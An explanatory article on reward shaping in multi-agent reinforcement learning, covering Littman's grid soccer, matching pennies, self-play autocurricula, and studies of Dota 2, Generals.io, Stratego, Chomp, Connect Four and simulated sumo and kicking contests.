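# Reward shaping in multi-agent reinforcement learning: when and why designers add hand-made reward terms

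## What a reward term does when several agents learn together

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The agent tries actions without being shown the right one, receives a reward after each, and gradually shifts towards the actions that have brought the most reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, two or more agents learn in the same environment, often as opponents. When they compete, the rules of the game already supply a reward, such as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, which is called the game reward. Designers often add terms of their own, such as a bonus for progress or a penalty for colliding or leaving the arena. A shaping term is any reward that a designer adds to the game reward to change what the agents learn or how fast they learn it, and adding such terms is called reward shaping.

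The effect of a shaping term on a single learner depends on that learner and its environment. When several agents learn together, the effect also depends on how the others respond, which causes much of the difficulty in multi-agent reward shaping.

### A soccer game on twenty squares

The basic vocabulary is easiest to learn from a small example, such as the two-player soccer game in Littman's 1994 paper *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*. The game is played on a grid of four squares by five. On each turn, both players pick one of five actions (north, south, east, west or stand still), and the program carries out the two moves in random order. A player who tries to step onto the other's square stays put, and the ball goes to the player already there. A player who carries the ball into the correct goal scores a point, and the board resets.

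The state is everything about the present moment that bears on what happens next. Here that means the two positions and who has the ball, which makes 20 × 19 × 2 = 760 possible states. A policy is a rule that gives, for every state, the probability of each action. The reward is +1 for scoring, −1 when the opponent scores, and 0 on all other steps. What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of all its future rewards, in which later rewards count for less:

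return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Littman set it to 0.9, so a goal three steps away is worth 0.73 of a point now and a goal ten steps away is worth 0.35. One can also read γ as the chance that the game continues after each move. Either way, it gives the players a reason to score sooner.

The discount factor, γ, can change which policy is best, even when the rewards stay the same. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a Mars rover that can return to base down a steep slope, with an even chance of destruction, or by a longer and safer route. The best policy takes the long route when γ = 0.95 and the slope when γ = 0.5. A designer's choice of discount factor can therefore affect what the agents learn even without a shaping term.

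Littman's soccer is a Markov game, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a rule that gives the probability of the next state given the current state and everyone's actions, and a separate reward function for each player. With one player, it reduces to a Markov decision process, the standard model of single-agent learning. A game is zero-sum if the players' rewards always add up to zero, as they do in Littman's soccer, and general-sum if they don't have to. A shaping term can move a game from one class to the other. For example, if player A gets an extra tenth of a point for each step with the ball and B's rewards stay the same, the rewards no longer always add up to zero.

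In a game, usually no policy is best against every opponent, so theorists look for strategies that are each best against the others. A best response is the strategy that earns a player the most against the others' given strategies. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines a Nash equilibrium as a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing only its own. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for each player to choose at random, playing each option a third of the time. An attacker in soccer also needs to choose at random when a defender blocks the way to goal, because a clever defender can stop any fixed choice indefinitely. Only a random choice between standing still and stepping around the defender guarantees an opening.

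### When the opponent learns too

The theory behind single-agent learning assumes that the environment follows fixed rules. An opponent who is also learning breaks this assumption, and Littman's experiment shows how badly a policy can then perform. He trained one policy against an opponent that moved at random, using Q-learning, a standard single-agent method that keeps a running estimate of the return from each action in each state. The policy won 99.4% of its completed games against that opponent but 26.1% against a simple hand-written player. Littman then froze the policy and trained a challenger to beat it, and the policy won no games against this challenger.

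A second Q-learning policy, which had trained against another learner, won 76.3% of its games against the hand-written player but, like the first, none against its own challenger. A policy's apparent strength can therefore depend heavily on its opponent. Q-learning looks for a policy without randomness, and every such policy in this game can be perfectly defended against. Littman's own method, which plans for the worst opponent, did better. The version trained against a copy of the same learner won 37.5% of its games against its challenger, where the ideal in a fair game is 50%.

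The opponent keeps changing during training. *A Survey and Critique of Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hernandez-Leal, Kartal and Taylor, 2018) lists this "moving target problem" among the reasons why learning among other learners is fundamentally harder than learning alone. The problem also weakens guarantees that learners will settle at an equilibrium. According to Albrecht and colleagues, the existing proofs cover only restricted kinds of game and mostly hold for particular algorithms.

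The main consequence for a reward designer is that a bonus given to one player can change how the other plays. Matching pennies is a simple example. Two players, Even and Odd, each show heads or tails. If the coins match, Even gains a point and Odd loses one. If they differ, Odd gains a point and Even loses one. At equilibrium, each player shows heads half the time, so both coins come up heads in a quarter of the rounds.

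Suppose a designer wants Even to show heads more often, and adds a bonus of 6 to Even's payoff whenever both coins show heads. If Odd keeps tossing a fair coin, the bonus works as planned. Even does best by always showing heads, so both coins show heads in half of all rounds. But if Odd also learns, it will respond to Even's heads by showing tails more often. Let q be the probability that Odd shows heads. Heads now earns Even 7q − (1 − q) on average, and tails earns (1 − q) − q. These must be equal at equilibrium, because otherwise Even would always choose the better one and Odd could exploit that. Setting them equal gives q = 1/5. Even's mix has to keep Odd indifferent, and since Odd's payoffs have not changed, Even still shows heads half the time. The bonus has changed Odd's behaviour but not Even's, and both coins now show heads in a tenth of rounds instead of a quarter.

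Taking the same 6 points from Odd that Even receives would make the game zero-sum again, but it would not restore the original equilibrium. Both players would now show heads one time in five, and Even would win 68% of the rounds instead of 50%. A designer who needs to preserve the equilibrium has to give the term a special form, of which potential-based shaping is the best known. These figures describe the equilibrium, and real learners may circle around it or never reach it. But Odd has an incentive to change its play as soon as Even starts to chase the bonus.

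### Opponents as a curriculum

An opponent's adaptation can also be useful, because it keeps giving an agent new problems to solve. In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) imagine a solitaire version of Go in which one player places black stones on a 19 × 19 board to surround as much territory as possible. The solution is to place stones along the edge of the board, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. Adding a second player with white stones turns the game into Go, which has occupied people for millennia. Each time one player finds a better strategy, the other has to find a response, which then gives the first player a new problem. Leibo and colleagues call such a self-generated sequence of challenges an autocurriculum.

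The usual way to produce an autocurriculum is self-play, in which an agent's opponents are current or earlier copies of itself, so they are never far above or below its level. This does not guarantee progress. In rock-paper-scissors the players can cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back forever, which Leibo and colleagues describe as an autocurriculum that "endlessly chases its own tail". An agent that forgets how to beat old strategies can fall into the same loop in a richer game, which is why successful self-play programs usually keep a stock of past opponents. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, found a related problem when they trained simulated four-legged and humanoid bodies in physical contests such as sumo wrestling and penalty shootouts. When each agent met only the newest version of its opponent, one side pulled ahead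 early and the other never recovered. Training was steadier when they picked opponents at random from older versions.

Competition already gives agents a series of tasks of rising difficulty, which is a good part of what a designer might hope to get from hand-made bonuses. This autocurriculum helps only agents that can play at all, though, and a humanoid that cannot yet stand learns little from an opponent that cannot stand either.

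### Pure competition and sparse reward

Learning from pure competition is easily confused with learning from sparse rewards. Agents learn from pure competition when the contest is their only source of reward. Their reward is sparse if it comes rarely, usually only when the game ends, and dense if it comes at most or all time steps.

Whether a reward is purely competitive is separate from whether it is sparse. People may treat the two as one because chess, with +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser, is both. The main reward in the hide-and-seek game of *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) is purely competitive but dense. After a head start for the hiders, each hider receives +1 at every step when the whole team is out of sight and −1 at every step when a seeker sees any of them, and the seekers receive the opposite. In the penalty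 shootout of Bansal and colleagues, a defender who had stopped the shot and was still standing at the end received an extra 500 points. This bonus is sparse, since it comes at most once a game, but it is not part of winning.

The distinction affects what an experiment can prove. Agents learning well from a contest reward at every step does not show that a reward only for the final win or loss would have been enough. If agents fail with only that final reward, giving the contest reward more often may be enough, without adding a reward for anything outside the contest.

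Purely competitive games are also not always zero-sum. In the sumo contest of Bansal and colleagues, the winner received +1000 and the loser −1000, but both received −1000 for a draw. A wrestler who is about to lose therefore gains nothing by holding out for a draw. This gives the agents a considerable incentive to fight decisively, but a reader looking for shaping terms could easily miss it because it is part of the scoring rule.

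### Why designers add terms

Hand-made terms serve three main purposes, and the shootout has an example of each.

Designers most often add a reward term to speed up learning. An untrained humanoid that moves its joints at random will almost never kick a ball past a defender, so it will almost never receive the reward for a goal. Bansal and colleagues therefore began training with a dense reward for simpler behavior, which for the kicker included forward speed and staying upright, with deductions for effort and hard impacts. A kicker that can walk will sometimes reach the ball, although walking alone does not win a shootout.

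Other terms keep agents playing the game the designer intended. The defender in the shootout has to stay within three units of the goal. If it goes farther, the game ends and it loses 1000 points, the same penalty as for letting in a goal. Without such a rule, a defender might find it easier to run out and knock over the kicker than to learn to save shots.

The third purpose is to encourage behavior that winning does not require, as the 500 points for still standing do. A save counts even if the defender ends up on the ground, but Bansal and colleagues found that this bonus, together with another for touching the ball, made the defending look more realistic.

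The training signal doesn't tell the learning algorithm about these purposes. The algorithm receives a single number at each step, the game reward plus the weighted sum of the added terms, and learns to increase the total in any way it can. Even a small term can matter a great deal if the agent receives it at every step. The humanoids' early reward included 5 points per step for staying upright, compared with 1000 for a win. If the two were simply added together in a game won after 200 steps, with the discount factor of 0.995 that Bansal and colleagues used, the upright bonus would be worth about 630 points from the first step and the win about 370, so most of the agent's reward would come from standing.

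### Measuring progress with Elo

It is harder to tell whether a reward term has helped when several agents learn together than in single-agent training, where a rising return normally means a better agent. An agent that plays against an equal copy of itself wins half its games throughout training, however much it improves. Baker and colleagues make the general point that reward alone is not enough to tell whether competing agents are improving evenly or have stagnated, and that ratings such as Elo are more reliable.

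Elo, which comes from chess, gives each player a number such that the difference between two players predicts their results. If one player leads by D points, its expected score per game, with a draw as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

Two agents with equal ratings are each expected to win 50% of their games against each other. An agent with a 150-point lead is expected to win about 70%, and one with a 400-point lead about 91%. Only differences between ratings matter, so a rating of 1500 in one experiment can't be compared with a 1500 in another unless the two experiments share opponents.

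Rating each player with a single number also assumes that players can be ranked from weakest to strongest. If three policies beat each other in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors, and play equally often, all three end up with the same rating. Their ratings predict an even match between any two of them, although the result of each match is certain. A player with a high rating against familiar opponents can also have a disastrous weakness against a new one. Littman's second Q-learning policy would have rated well above the random and hand-written players, but a challenger trained to beat it won every time.

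## Testing whether winning and losing is reward enough

A shaping term is only worth adding if agents do worse without it, so it makes sense to train first on the game reward alone, which in many contests is only the final win or loss. If the agents play well enough, the designer can stop there. Otherwise, the run provides a baseline for judging any term added later, and the way the agents fail can suggest what kind of help they need.

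### Why the game reward may teach too little

A reward for winning and losing fails most simply when untrained agents rarely win. In Generals.io, a browser strategy game, two players build armies on a grid of up to 23 × 23 cells, and whoever captures the other's base, called a general, wins. Each player sees only its own cells and the ones next to them. The generals start at least 17 steps apart, and Straka, Lisý and Schmid report in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that an untrained agent rarely stumbles on the enemy's general at that distance. In their training setup, a game ends at 2,048 turns with 0 for both players, and an agent that receives almost only zeros can't tell good moves from bad ones.

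Some games with a sparse reward avoid this problem. In Connect Four, two players drop discs into a grid of 42 cells until one has four in a row. Even if both play at random, one of them nearly always wins within 42 moves, so an agent in self-play gets informative rewards from its first game. The designer therefore needs to know both how often the reward comes and how often unskilled play produces a winner.

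Long games cause a different problem, because the final result shows little about which moves led to it. OpenAI (2018), which was training agents to play the video game Dota 2, counted about 20,000 moves in a typical game, most of which had only a minor effect on their own. Games of Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, often last hundreds of moves. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes its decisions as having "no obvious link between action and outcome".

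Learning from wins and losses alone can take a very large number of games. Suppose a move raises the chance of winning from 50% to 51%. An observer who sees only final results would need about 20,000 games with the move and 20,000 without it for the difference to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for telling an effect from chance. A long game contains hundreds or thousands of such moves, and the agent has to learn about all of them from the same results.

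Most modern algorithms make sparse rewards easier to learn from by using a value function, a part of the network that learns to predict the final result from the current position. If the predicted chance of winning rises from 50% to 60% after a move, the algorithm can give the move credit without waiting for the game to end. An action's advantage is how much better or worse it turns out than expected. A good value function gives the agent feedback at every step even when the reward is sparse, but it has to learn its predictions from the same wins and losses, so it helps little early in training.

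The discount factor, γ, can further weaken a reward that comes only at the end of a game. During one training run, OpenAI raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997. Even at the higher setting, a win 20,000 moves away is worth only about 0.25% of its full value, and at the lower one it is worth practically nothing. Straka and colleagues set γ to 1 for Generals.io, so a win counts the same however far away it is.

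### OpenAI's test in Dota 2

OpenAI ran an early test of the game reward in the one-against-one version of Dota 2. Each player controls a character called a hero and fights alongside creeps, computer-controlled soldiers that march towards the enemy. In August 2017, OpenAI's agent for this version beat several leading professionals. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes the agent's shaped reward as incentives for winning and for basic measures such as health and last hits, the killing blows on creeps that earn a player gold.

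In the later experiment, OpenAI rewarded an agent based only on whether it won or lost. It learned about ten times more slowly than the shaped agents, and its progress partly stalled in the middle of training, whereas their learning curves usually rose smoothly. On TrueSkill, a skill rating like Elo, it reached 70, which OpenAI considered semi-professional level. OpenAI's best one-against-one agent had reached 90.

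OpenAI listed this among its surprising findings because the agent had done so well. It is harder to tell from the result how much shaping added, because it comes from one run, and OpenAI compared it with its best agent to date, which had also benefited from months of other improvements. The run used 4,500 processor cores and 16 GPUs, while OpenAI was using 128,000 cores and 256 GPUs for the five-player game. More training might have closed some of the gap.

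The same project has a smaller example of a reward term that turned out to be unnecessary. In creep blocking, a hero walks in front of its own creeps to slow them down, so that the fighting starts closer to its own side's defences. This happens before the opponent appears, and OpenAI at first trained it separately, with its own reward. Later, a team member left a two-against-two model training during a holiday to see how much a longer run would help, and the model learned to block creeps without any reward for doing so. Models had learned the skill sooner with the dedicated reward, but longer training could replace it. This finding concerns only the creep-blocking reward, so it doesn't show that the model could have managed without any shaping.

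### Two agents for Generals.io

Two studies of Generals.io provide better evidence, though they seem at first to disagree. *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (Straka and Schmid, 2025) found that shaping made a large difference. A year later, Straka and colleagues trained a far stronger agent without it.

Straka and Schmid trained a network to predict the moves of strong human players in 16,320 recorded games, then improved it through self-play. One version received only the win-or-loss reward. Another also received a potential-based shaping term, which rewarded gains in land, army and castles (cells that produce more army) relative to the opponent. The shaped agent won 71.9% of 2,000 games against the unshaped one. The unshaped agent had settled into massing its army and attacking, which experienced players could fend off. The shaped agent focused more on building a material lead and avoided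 unnecessary risks.

The two agents looked much closer in strength when they played the network trained only to imitate humans. The unshaped agent won 68.8% of its games and the shaped agent 73.6%. The shaped agent's lead is about 160 Elo points in direct games, but only about 40 when inferred from the games against the imitator. Much of the shaped agent's success in direct games may therefore have come from punishing the unshaped agent's reckless attacks, which the imitator was less able to do.

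Straka and colleagues trained the 2026 agent from random weights, with no human games and no shaping term. In two months on the game's public ladder, it came first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of its 1,147 rated games. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, in records that run a little past those two months. It also beat the 2025 agent 22–1, with the one loss due to a connection failure. Its self-play games averaged about 730 turns, so a reward only at the end was enough even in long games.

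| | 2025 agent | 2026 agent |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Imitation of strong human players | Random weights |
| Reward | Win or loss, plus a potential-based term | Win or loss only |
| Training opponents | Its three most recent predecessors | Its current self |
| Distance between generals in training | At least 15 steps | 2–6 steps at first, 17–28 at the end |
| Self-play training | 36 hours on one H100 GPU | 7 days on four H200 GPUs |
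| Result on the public ladder | Among the top 25 players | First for ten weeks |

The 2026 agent used nearly twenty times as many GPU-hours as Straka and Schmid's, and the gap in turns played was even larger because it trained in a much faster simulator. Straka and Schmid's simulator ran about 3,500 turns per second on a 12-core processor, so it would play some 450 million turns in 36 hours. The 2026 agent trained on about 40 billion turns. Straka and Schmid gave long games and limited computing power as their reasons for shaping the reward.

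The studies also used different networks, opponents and starting points, so comparing the two agents can't isolate the effect of the reward. Straka and colleagues tested that effect in a separate ablation, an experiment that removes one component and keeps the rest the same.

### The same agent with and without shaping

The ablation compared four training runs that used the win-or-loss reward alone with four that added a potential-based term for the players' relative land and army. The network, learning algorithm and maps were the same throughout. Both groups used the same four seeds, one per run, where a seed is the number that determines a run's random choices. Each run lasted 48 hours on one GPU, or about 10,000 iterations, each a round of self-play followed by a network update. Straka and colleagues then had 104 saved versions of the agents play each other in a round-robin tournament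 and fitted Elo ratings to the results.

For the first 1,500 iterations, the shaped runs were behind on average. From 2,500 to 6,000 iterations, every shaped run was ahead of its unshaped partner. The average lead was 149 Elo at 5,000 and 6,000 iterations, but had fallen to 93 Elo by 10,000. The best unshaped run was then rated higher than two of the four shaped runs.

The shaped runs' final lead varied widely between seeds. In two pairs the runs were level, with differences of +2 and −1 Elo, while in the other two the shaped run led by 152 and 219. With only four pairs, the standard error of the 93 Elo average is about 55, so the data at 10,000 iterations are compatible with either no lasting benefit from shaping or a large one. The evidence for a lead in the middle of training is much stronger, because that lead appeared in all four pairs over thousands of iterations.

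At 5,000 iterations, after about 24 hours on one GPU, the shaped agents won 75% of their direct games against unshaped agents. This is close to the 71.9% that Straka and Schmid found with a similar training budget. The two setups were very different, so the agreement may be partly luck, but it suggests that the earlier result was sound for its budget. The results conflict only if one reads the 2025 result as a claim about any amount of training.

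Straka and colleagues suggest that the advantage of shaping would shrink further with more training. Their final agent trained on more than ten times as many turns as the runs in the ablation, but they didn't train a shaped agent at that scale. A shaped version might have become stronger still, or beaten the best humans sooner. The 2026 agent shows that superhuman play in this game doesn't require a shaping term, though adding one might have saved time or money.

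A designer can also get more out of a sparse reward by changing the learning algorithm. Straka and colleagues noticed that many turns come after one side has effectively won, when no move makes much difference and the advantages are close to zero. They therefore updated the network on only the quarter of moves with the largest advantages, positive or negative, which doubled the number of iterations in a day. In a separate test of several such filters, the filtered runs finished 150 to 250 Elo above the unfiltered ones after 24 hours. That gain is at least as large as the 149-point lead from shaping, but the comparison is rough because the ratings come from different tournaments.

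The same test shows that a designer could easily give up on the game reward too soon. Of the five runs that kept a quarter of the moves, two were still rated below 1,000 after about 4,600 iterations, while the other three were above 1,900. The two slow runs began to improve only after about 16 and 20 hours. By the end of the day, one had reached 1,934, higher than every unfiltered run, and the other 1,669. Anyone who had trained only one of these and stopped after 15 hours would probably have blamed the reward. OpenAI's win-or-loss agent also plateaued before improving again, so a plateau alone is weak evidence that agents need a shaping term. Training several seeds for long enough helps to distinguish a reward that doesn't work from a run that starts late.

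### Starting the game closer to a win

The 2026 agent did have important human help in the form of a curriculum, a sequence of tasks ordered from easy to hard. Straka and colleagues found that training directly on full-size maps was ineffective because random play so rarely reached the enemy general, so they varied the difficulty by changing how far apart the generals started.

At first the generals were 2–6 steps apart, so even an agent moving almost at random would sometimes capture one. The distance then rose to 4–8 steps, 6–13, 11–17 and finally 17–28. The agent advanced to the next stage when it won at least 60% of 512 test games against an opponent that moved at random.

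The curriculum uses human knowledge to choose the starting positions instead of the reward. Straka and Schmid had drawn on their understanding of the game when they decided to reward land, armies and castles. The curriculum depends on knowing that nearby generals are easier to capture, which takes less strategic judgement and doesn't require the designer to decide how much a castle is worth. Its final stage also uses the same minimum distance between generals as the real game, so the agent finishes training on the task it will face. A bonus that stays in the reward may keep pulling the agent away from that task unless its form leaves good play unchanged.

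Both the shaped and unshaped runs used the curriculum, so the ablation doesn't show how well shaping works without one. The results do suggest that the curriculum and shaping address different problems. The curriculum gave agents a chance to win early in training, when the shaped runs had no advantage. Shaping helped later, when the agents could win but still had to work out which of several hundred moves had mattered. A possible reason for the shaped runs' slow start is that land and army are a distraction when the enemy general is a few steps away and a quick attack wins, but Straka and colleagues did not test this.

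Imitating human players served a similar purpose for the 2025 agent. After three hours of training on recorded games, the network could already beat mediocre players, so it didn't have to discover by chance how to capture a general. The designers then added shaping, which mainly changed the agent's style of play.

Varying the starting conditions can also make an agent's experience more varied. OpenAI's first one-against-one agent beat computer-controlled opponents but struggled against humans. OpenAI then randomised properties such as the units' health, speed and starting level during training, and the agent began to beat humans. When a test player later began winning consistently, OpenAI increased the randomisation and the player started to lose. These changes did not add a reward for any particular behaviour.

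To build a curriculum of starting positions, a designer needs a simulator that can set them up and a reasonable idea of which ones are easy. Distance is a convenient measure of difficulty in Generals.io because a player wins by reaching a particular cell. In a game won by gradually accumulating small advantages, it may be harder to construct positions that are close to a win and still useful for learning the full game.

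### Stratego and the problem of unstable learning

The credit problem is about as hard in Stratego as in any board game. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. A piece's identity stays hidden until it meets an enemy piece, so success often depends on bluffing. Perolat and colleagues trained an agent called DeepNash entirely through self-play. It won 42 of 50 ranked matches on Gravon, the largest online platform for the game, and rose to third place.

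Perolat and colleagues did modify the reward, but in a way that has nothing to do with Stratego. They wanted to keep the two players from cycling endlessly. For a player who takes action a against an opponent's action b, the modified reward in a game with simultaneous moves is

r − η log(π(a) / π_ref(a)) + η log(π′(b) / π′_ref(b)).

Here r is the game reward, π and π′ are the two players' current policies, and π_ref and π′_ref are fixed reference policies. A player's reward falls when it chooses an action more often than its reference policy does, and rises when its opponent does the same. The number η sets how strongly this pulls each policy towards its reference. Once learning settles, the resulting policies become the new references and the process repeats.

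Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, the coin game between Even and Odd. They start with reference policies that show heads 99.9% of the time and set η to 0.2. Learning first settles at 89.6% heads for Even and 26.3% for Odd. These percentages become the new references, and after further rounds both players approach the equilibrium of 50%. As the policies and their references converge, the logarithms go to zero and the added reward disappears.

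By a strict definition this is a shaping term, but it assigns no value to particular pieces or positions, and the same formula applies to matching pennies and Stratego. Perolat and colleagues contrast it with the game-specific shaping in earlier projects such as Dota 2, which they consider helpful but hard to tune and to transfer to new games.

DeepNash's play also shows how a designer might have chosen a bad shaping term. In one match it had lost two strong pieces, a 7 and an 8, but its opponent had revealed many of its own best pieces. DeepNash put its chance of winning at about 70%, and it won. In another position it could have captured a 6 with its 9 but never considered the move, probably because the capture would have revealed the 9. An agent that learns only from results can learn the value of keeping a piece hidden, but a bonus for capturing pieces, an obvious shaping term for Stratego,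 would have rewarded the capture that DeepNash avoided.

A later agent, Ataraxos, went further by beating Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. The journal *Nature* published the work in September 2026, according to Zewe (2026), in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*. Ataraxos starts from scratch, and in self-play its network shifts probability towards decisions that lead to wins. During a match, it also samples possible identities for the hidden pieces and uses search to improve each move. Its training cost a few thousand dollars, whereas earlier industrial research on Stratego had used millions of dollars' worth of computing.

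Sokota and colleagues attribute the success of the self-play stage to combining large updates with strong regularisation early in training, then reducing both as training went on. Regularisation here means a pressure that keeps the policy from changing too abruptly or becoming too predictable. This combination kept the agent from cycling between strategies while still letting it learn quickly at the start. The main obstacle in Stratego therefore seems to have been unstable learning, which a more frequent reward would not necessarily have fixed. A designer who sees agents cycle between strategies should look at the learning algorithm before adding bonuses.

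### When strong play is not enough

An agent can beat the best humans without playing perfectly. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) tests how close an agent can get to perfect play when its only reward is the result. It uses AlphaZero, a method DeepMind developed for Go, chess and shogi. At each turn, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations, guided by a network that suggests moves and predicts the result. The network then learns to suggest the moves the search preferred and to predict who won.

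Kong and colleagues chose two games, Connect Four and Chomp, for which a computer solver can identify the best moves. In Chomp, players take turns picking a square on a rectangular board and removing it along with every square below it and to its right. The top-left square is poisoned, and whoever takes it loses. For each game or board size, they trained agents with three seeds, recorded 60 games of self-play and compared the moves with the solver's.

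AlphaZero played no perfect games in Connect Four or on the two rectangular Chomp boards. In Connect Four it chose a best move 79% of the time, but its first mistake usually came within the first two moves. On the larger Chomp board it found a best move less than half the time.

Kong and colleagues then added an auxiliary loss, an extra measure of error that training minimizes alongside the usual ones. This loss was large when the network gave a low probability to the moves the solver rated best.

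| Game | Perfect games, AlphaZero alone | Perfect games, with auxiliary loss | Best moves, AlphaZero alone | Best moves, with auxiliary loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | 0 of 60 | 34 of 60 | 61% | 95% |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | 0 of 60 | 60 of 60 | 47% | 100% |
| Connect Four | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 79% | 85% |

An auxiliary loss differs from a reward term because it doesn't change the return. A reward for choosing the solver's moves would become part of the return, so the agent would learn to collect it and the value function would learn to predict it. The auxiliary loss instead adjusts the network's suggested moves directly. In Kong and colleagues' experiment, the value function still learned only from wins and losses.

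One reason for AlphaZero's mistakes is that a win doesn't prove that the moves leading to it were good. In 14% of the Connect Four positions that the solver evaluated as lost for the player to move, that player went on to win because the opponent made a mistake. The value function then learned from a misleading result. The auxiliary loss did not remove this problem, and the Connect Four figure rose to 17%.

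But sparse rewards can't be the whole explanation. Kong and colleagues also tried Chomp on square boards, where the first player can win simply by taking the square diagonally next to the poisoned one and then mirroring the opponent's moves. In the games they recorded on 9 × 9 and 10 × 10 boards, AlphaZero found a winning move whenever one existed. The reward was just as sparse as on the rectangular boards, but the winning strategy was much easier to learn.

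Kong and colleagues did not vary the amount of search or the size of the network, so more computing power might have removed some of the mistakes. Even with the auxiliary loss, the agent that played 60 perfect games on the 10 × 11 board chose a best move in only 83% of positions generated with random moves, probably because perfect play had rarely taken it to such positions. The auxiliary loss also requires a solver, which a designer will seldom have for a game that is still worth training an agent to play.

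## Extra rewards that help agents find winning play

Lux AI, a programming contest in which each player runs robots and factories, is another game in which untrained agents practically never see a win. According to *Centralized control for multi-agent RL in a complex Real-Time-Strategy game* (2023), a factory starts with 150 units of water and uses one per turn. To get more, robots must dig up ice and bring it to a factory for refining. Untrained agents don't find this sequence, so both players lose all their factories at turn 150. The designers therefore began by rewarding only digging and refining ice, and proposed switching later to a reward based on the final score.

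Designers can start games closer to a win, as Straka and colleagues did in Generals.io, but this is harder when the agent lacks a skill it needs from almost any starting position, such as walking. Designers then usually add a dense reward for the missing skill and remove the reward once agents can win without it.

### Four contests between simulated bodies

Bansal and colleagues put two simulated bodies, a four-legged "ant" with 8 motorised joints and a humanoid with 17, into four contests. They gave each contest a dense reward for the early part of training.

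| Contest | How to win | Early dense reward |
|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal | Be first to reach the goal behind the opponent | Forward speed and standing, minus distance to the goal |
| You Shall Not Pass | Runner: reach the goal. Blocker: stop the runner and stay standing | Runner: as in Run to Goal. Blocker: standing, plus the runner's distance from the goal |
| Sumo | Knock the opponent down or push it out of the ring | Standing, minus distance from the centre of the ring |
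| Kick and Defend | Kicker: get the ball through a goal 6 units wide. Defender: prevent this | Kicker: forward speed and standing, minus its distance to the ball and the ball's distance to the goal. Defender: standing in front of the goal, plus the ball's distance from it |

The game reward is +1000 for the winner and −1000 for the loser, with a few exceptions. Both agents get −1000 if neither reaches the goal in Run to Goal or if a Sumo match ends in a draw. A blocker that stops the runner but ends up on the ground gets 0.

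All the dense rewards also include small penalties for effort and hard impacts. A humanoid gains 5 points at each step when the centre of its body is at least one unit above the ground and loses 5 otherwise, while an ant gains or loses 1. Bansal and colleagues adapted these terms from earlier work on walking without tuning their weights, and none of the terms rewards pushing, tackling or dodging.

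### Fading out the dense reward

Annealing means changing a weight gradually during training, often down to zero. Bansal and colleagues annealed the dense reward with the formula

r_t = α s_t + (1 − α) R_t.

Here s_t is the dense reward at step t, and R_t is the game reward, which is zero until the last step. The weight α starts at 1 and falls linearly to 0 over 500 training iterations, or 1,000 in Kick and Defend. Each iteration used 409,600 steps of play, so 500 iterations come to about 205 million steps. The decline took roughly 10–15% of a typical training run, and the agents trained on the game reward alone for the rest.

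The formula phases in the game reward as it phases out the dense one, so at the very start of training a win adds nothing to the return. A simplified Sumo match shows how this changes an agent's incentives. Suppose a humanoid has learned to stand. If it doesn't attack, the match ends in a draw after 500 steps, and if it does, it wins or loses at step 200. The approximate returns below count only the standing bonus and the match result, and again use a discount factor of 0.995.

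| Iteration | α | Attack and win | Attack and lose | Stand until the draw | Chance of winning needed to justify an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 633 | 633 | 918 | None is high enough |
| 250 | 0.5 | 500 | 133 | 418 | 78% |
| 500 | 0 | 367 | −367 | −82 | 39% |

At first the agent does better to avoid winning, because a win ends the match and stops the standing bonuses. A certain win becomes better than a draw at about iteration 194. By iteration 500, an attack is worth trying even if it is more likely to fail than succeed, because a draw brings the same 1000-point penalty as a loss, only later.

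### What happened when the dense reward stayed

Bansal and colleagues tested the annealing by training other agents on the sum of the dense reward and the game reward throughout training. They then had the two kinds of agent play each other in Sumo and in Kick and Defend, with 800 games at each of several points in training. The agents trained with annealing clearly won in both games, and in Kick and Defend they won both as kickers and as defenders. The agents that kept the dense reward also needed more experience to learn.

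In Sumo, these agents learned to stand and to move towards the centre of the ring. In Kick and Defend, the defender learned to stay on its feet but not to stop the ball. The kicker carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it, which made it easy to stop.

The formula helps explain why an agent with the permanent reward keeps standing instead of attacking. The sum of the two rewards is exactly twice their mixture at α = 0.5, and doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best. The agent therefore faces the same incentives throughout training that an annealed agent faces at iteration 250. In the simplified match, it should attack only if it has at least a 78% chance of winning. An agent that has barely practised attacking will rarely have such good odds, so it keeps standing and gets no practice.

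The opponent makes this worse because both agents collect 5 points for every step they leave each other alone. In a zero-sum game, they couldn't both gain from a truce. Two agents that stand still also don't push each other to improve, so the autocurriculum stalls.

The kicker's behaviour probably has a different cause. Its dense reward falls as it gets farther from the ball and as the ball gets farther from the goal. If it kicks the ball 3 units toward the goal and stays where it is, the ball is 3 units closer to the goal but 3 units farther from the kicker, so the two changes cancel. If it carries the ball the same 3 units, it stays close to the ball and its reward rises. Each term seems sensible for a beginner, who has to reach the ball before doing anything with it, but together they remove much of the reward for kicking.

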